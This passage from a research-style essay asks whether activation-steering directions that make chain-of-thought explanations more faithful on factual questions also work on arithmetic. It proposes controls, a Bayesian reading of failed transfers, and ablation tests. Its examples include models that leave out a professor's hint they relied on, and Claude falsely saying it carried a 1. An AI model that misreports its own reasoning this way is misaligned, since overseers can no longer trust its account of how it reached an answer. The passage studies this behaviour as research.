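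**The direction may encode a cue or a format.** Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested context faithfulness by asking models to summarise documents whose main claim either agreed or conflicted with the model's beliefs. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along one direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76 to 93 per cent. But they call it an "override direction", because it separates wording that attributes a claim to its source from wording that signals disagreement. A bare sum contains no attributed claim, so a direction of this kind might have no effect on arithmetic.

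Poor labels can cause a similar problem. Jia and Mu first sorted their continuations largely by keywords, and a probe predicted the three types of behaviour with 99.9 per cent accuracy. With better labels, accuracy on the same vectors fell to 75.0 per cent. The first probe had mostly learned to recognise the kind of mistake the researchers had inserted. In their original dataset, changed numbers appeared only in GSM8K and misleading statements only in the other tests. A direction based on the first labels could therefore have differed between arithmetic and general knowledge only because the researchers had used different mistakes.

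**The relevant structure may involve more than one direction.** In Jia and Mu's study, no single direction changed the outcome for more than 5 per cent of the continuations that had carried a mistake through. A combination of eight directions changed it for 14 of 57, or 24.6 per cent. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 37 per cent, but the result suggests that one direction captured only part of the relevant structure.

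Several directions may also have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues built some directions from differences of means and found others by adjusting a vector until the model gave the desired kind of response. On GPQA, the two kinds had similar effects even though they were almost perpendicular, with cosines within 0.04 of zero. Arithmetic might be affected by one of these directions and not another. Yan's experiments on Llama 3 8B are another reason for caution, because the direction for a digit changed with the digit next to it.

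**The direction may affect what the model reports but not how it calculates.** Steering made Gemma 3 12B mention the professor hint more often, but the model still chose the hinted answer about as often as before. On MMLU, mentions rose from 62 to 89 per cent, while the share of hinted answers rose from 32 to 35 per cent. The direction seems to have changed what the model reported about its reasoning, with little effect on what determined its answer.

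Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but falsely said it had carried the 1. A faithfulness direction that corrected this explanation would leave the answer at 95, so a researcher who scored only answers would record a failure. A researcher who scored explanations might also find no change, perhaps because the part of Claude that writes them has no information about how it added. Neither result would show whether Claude uses some of the same components to add numbers and to recall capitals.

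### How much should a failure change one's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these explanations. Let *S* be the hypothesis that separate mechanisms control faithfulness on facts and on sums, *H* the hypothesis that one mechanism controls both, and *F* the observation that a factual direction fails on sums. Then

$$P(S \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F \mid S)\,P(S) + P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}$$

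The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and no experiment has measured them. Suppose that someone initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. If the mechanisms are separate, the direction will usually fail, say 90 per cent of the time. If there is one mechanism, a simple experiment might still fail 60 per cent of the time, because the sums are too easy, the layer is wrong or the direction encodes a format. The probability of separate mechanisms is then

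$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.60$$

The failure has moved this person only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose that good controls cut the chance of failure under a shared mechanism from 60 to 10 per cent. The same observation gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.90$$

The final probability also depends on the initial one. Someone who starts with a 20 per cent probability of separate mechanisms would move to 27 per cent after the uncontrolled failure and to 69 per cent after the controlled one.

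With these numbers, a success would be more informative than a failure. Without controls, the direction would work on sums 40 per cent of the time if the mechanism were shared and 10 per cent if it weren't. A success would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 50 to 80 per cent, but a failure would lower it only to 40 per cent.

Repeating a flawed experiment would add little evidence. Ten experiments that all steer at the wrong layer, for example, will all fail for the same reason. If the ten failures were independent, each would multiply the odds in favour of separate mechanisms by 1.5, and together they would raise the probability from 50 to about 98 per cent.

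The calculation also concerns only mechanisms that control faithfulness, so a 90 per cent probability for *S* wouldn't make it 90 per cent likely that the model uses separate circuits to retrieve facts and do arithmetic.

### An experiment that could tell

A better experiment would begin by matching the questions. One set could ask the model to recall numbers, such as the number of keys on a piano, and the other could ask for sums with the same answers. Each question would include the same kind of hint, such as a wrong answer attributed to a professor. The researchers would adjust the difficulty until the hint changed the model's answer about equally often on facts and on sums. To measure this, they would ask each question with and without the hint, because the model might give the hinted answer even without it.

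For Emergent Unfaithfulness, Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair follow the same template and differ only in the claim, and some of the claims are mathematical. Similar pairs could help separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of a document's length or style.

The researchers would then look for one direction on the factual questions and another on the sums, and test both directions on both tasks. They would search the same layers, token positions and strengths for each direction. The search should use different questions from the final test. Nguyen and colleagues did not keep them separate when they chose layers. The researchers should also test a small set of directions together, in case a single direction isn't enough.

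The experiment also needs a positive control, an intervention that has been shown to make the model more faithful on these sums. The direction found on sums might provide one. If it doesn't, Minder and colleagues' direction could at least show that steering can affect the calculation, though not that chain-of-thought faithfulness is steerable on these sums.

Steering with random directions of the same size would show how much of any change comes from general disruption. Researchers should also report separately whether the model used the hint, whether it mentioned it and whether its answer was correct. Pooling different types of examples can mislead. Jia and Mu found that steering changed almost nothing within each type. Their first summary seemed to show steering raising the error rate from 5.3 to as much as 30.3 per cent because it mixed types with very different error rates.

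A failure also needs a margin of error. For the net change Δ, the approximate 90 per cent margin is

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{started}} + p_{\text{stopped}} - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

where the two *p* terms are the shares of responses that started and stopped mentioning the hint. For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, these were 22 and 16 per cent of 139 responses, which gives a margin of about 9 points. An experiment on sums that found no change, with the same margin, couldn't rule out an effect as large as the 6 points found on GPQA. Halving the margin would take about four times as many questions.

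With these controls in place, the combination of results would matter more than any single failure:

| Direction found on facts | Direction found on sums | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works only on facts | Works only on sums | The model controls faithfulness differently on the two tasks |
| Works on both | Works on both | The tasks share a control mechanism, possibly one for reporting |
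| Works only on facts | Works on both | The tasks share something that the factual direction misses |
| Works only on facts | Works only on facts | Factual questions are easier to steer, wherever the direction comes from |
| Works only on facts | Works on neither | The experiment has found no way to steer these sums |
| Works on neither | Works on neither | The directions are ineffective, and the comparison is uninformative |

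Nguyen and colleagues' results might lead one to expect the fourth pattern, and Jia and Mu's results resemble the last. In the fourth, fifth and last patterns, a researcher who tested only the factual direction on sums would see the same failure as in the first.

Even the first pattern needs to be compared with how directions transfer between sets of factual questions. Lou and colleagues' directions, for example, transferred unevenly between sets of factual conflicts. If directions fail to transfer between two sets of facts as often as between facts and sums, the failure on sums doesn't show a special division between recall and calculation.

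Researchers would need ablation as well as steering to complete the argument, because the directions may control only what the model reports. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could switch off the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found to matter for addition, then steer the model along the direction found on sums. If steering still made the model mention the hint more often, the direction probably wouldn't depend on those neurons. The model might rely on hints more once it could no longer add, so researchers would need to compare steered and unsteered runs with the neurons switched off in both.

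To test whether the answers come from separate circuits, researchers would also need to disable the components that matter most for each task and measure accuracy on both. A double dissociation, in which each ablation mainly hurt its own task, would support separate circuits whether or not any faithfulness direction transferred. If each ablation ruined both tasks, even a well-controlled failure to steer arithmetic would suggest only that the model controls faithfulness differently for facts and arithmetic.
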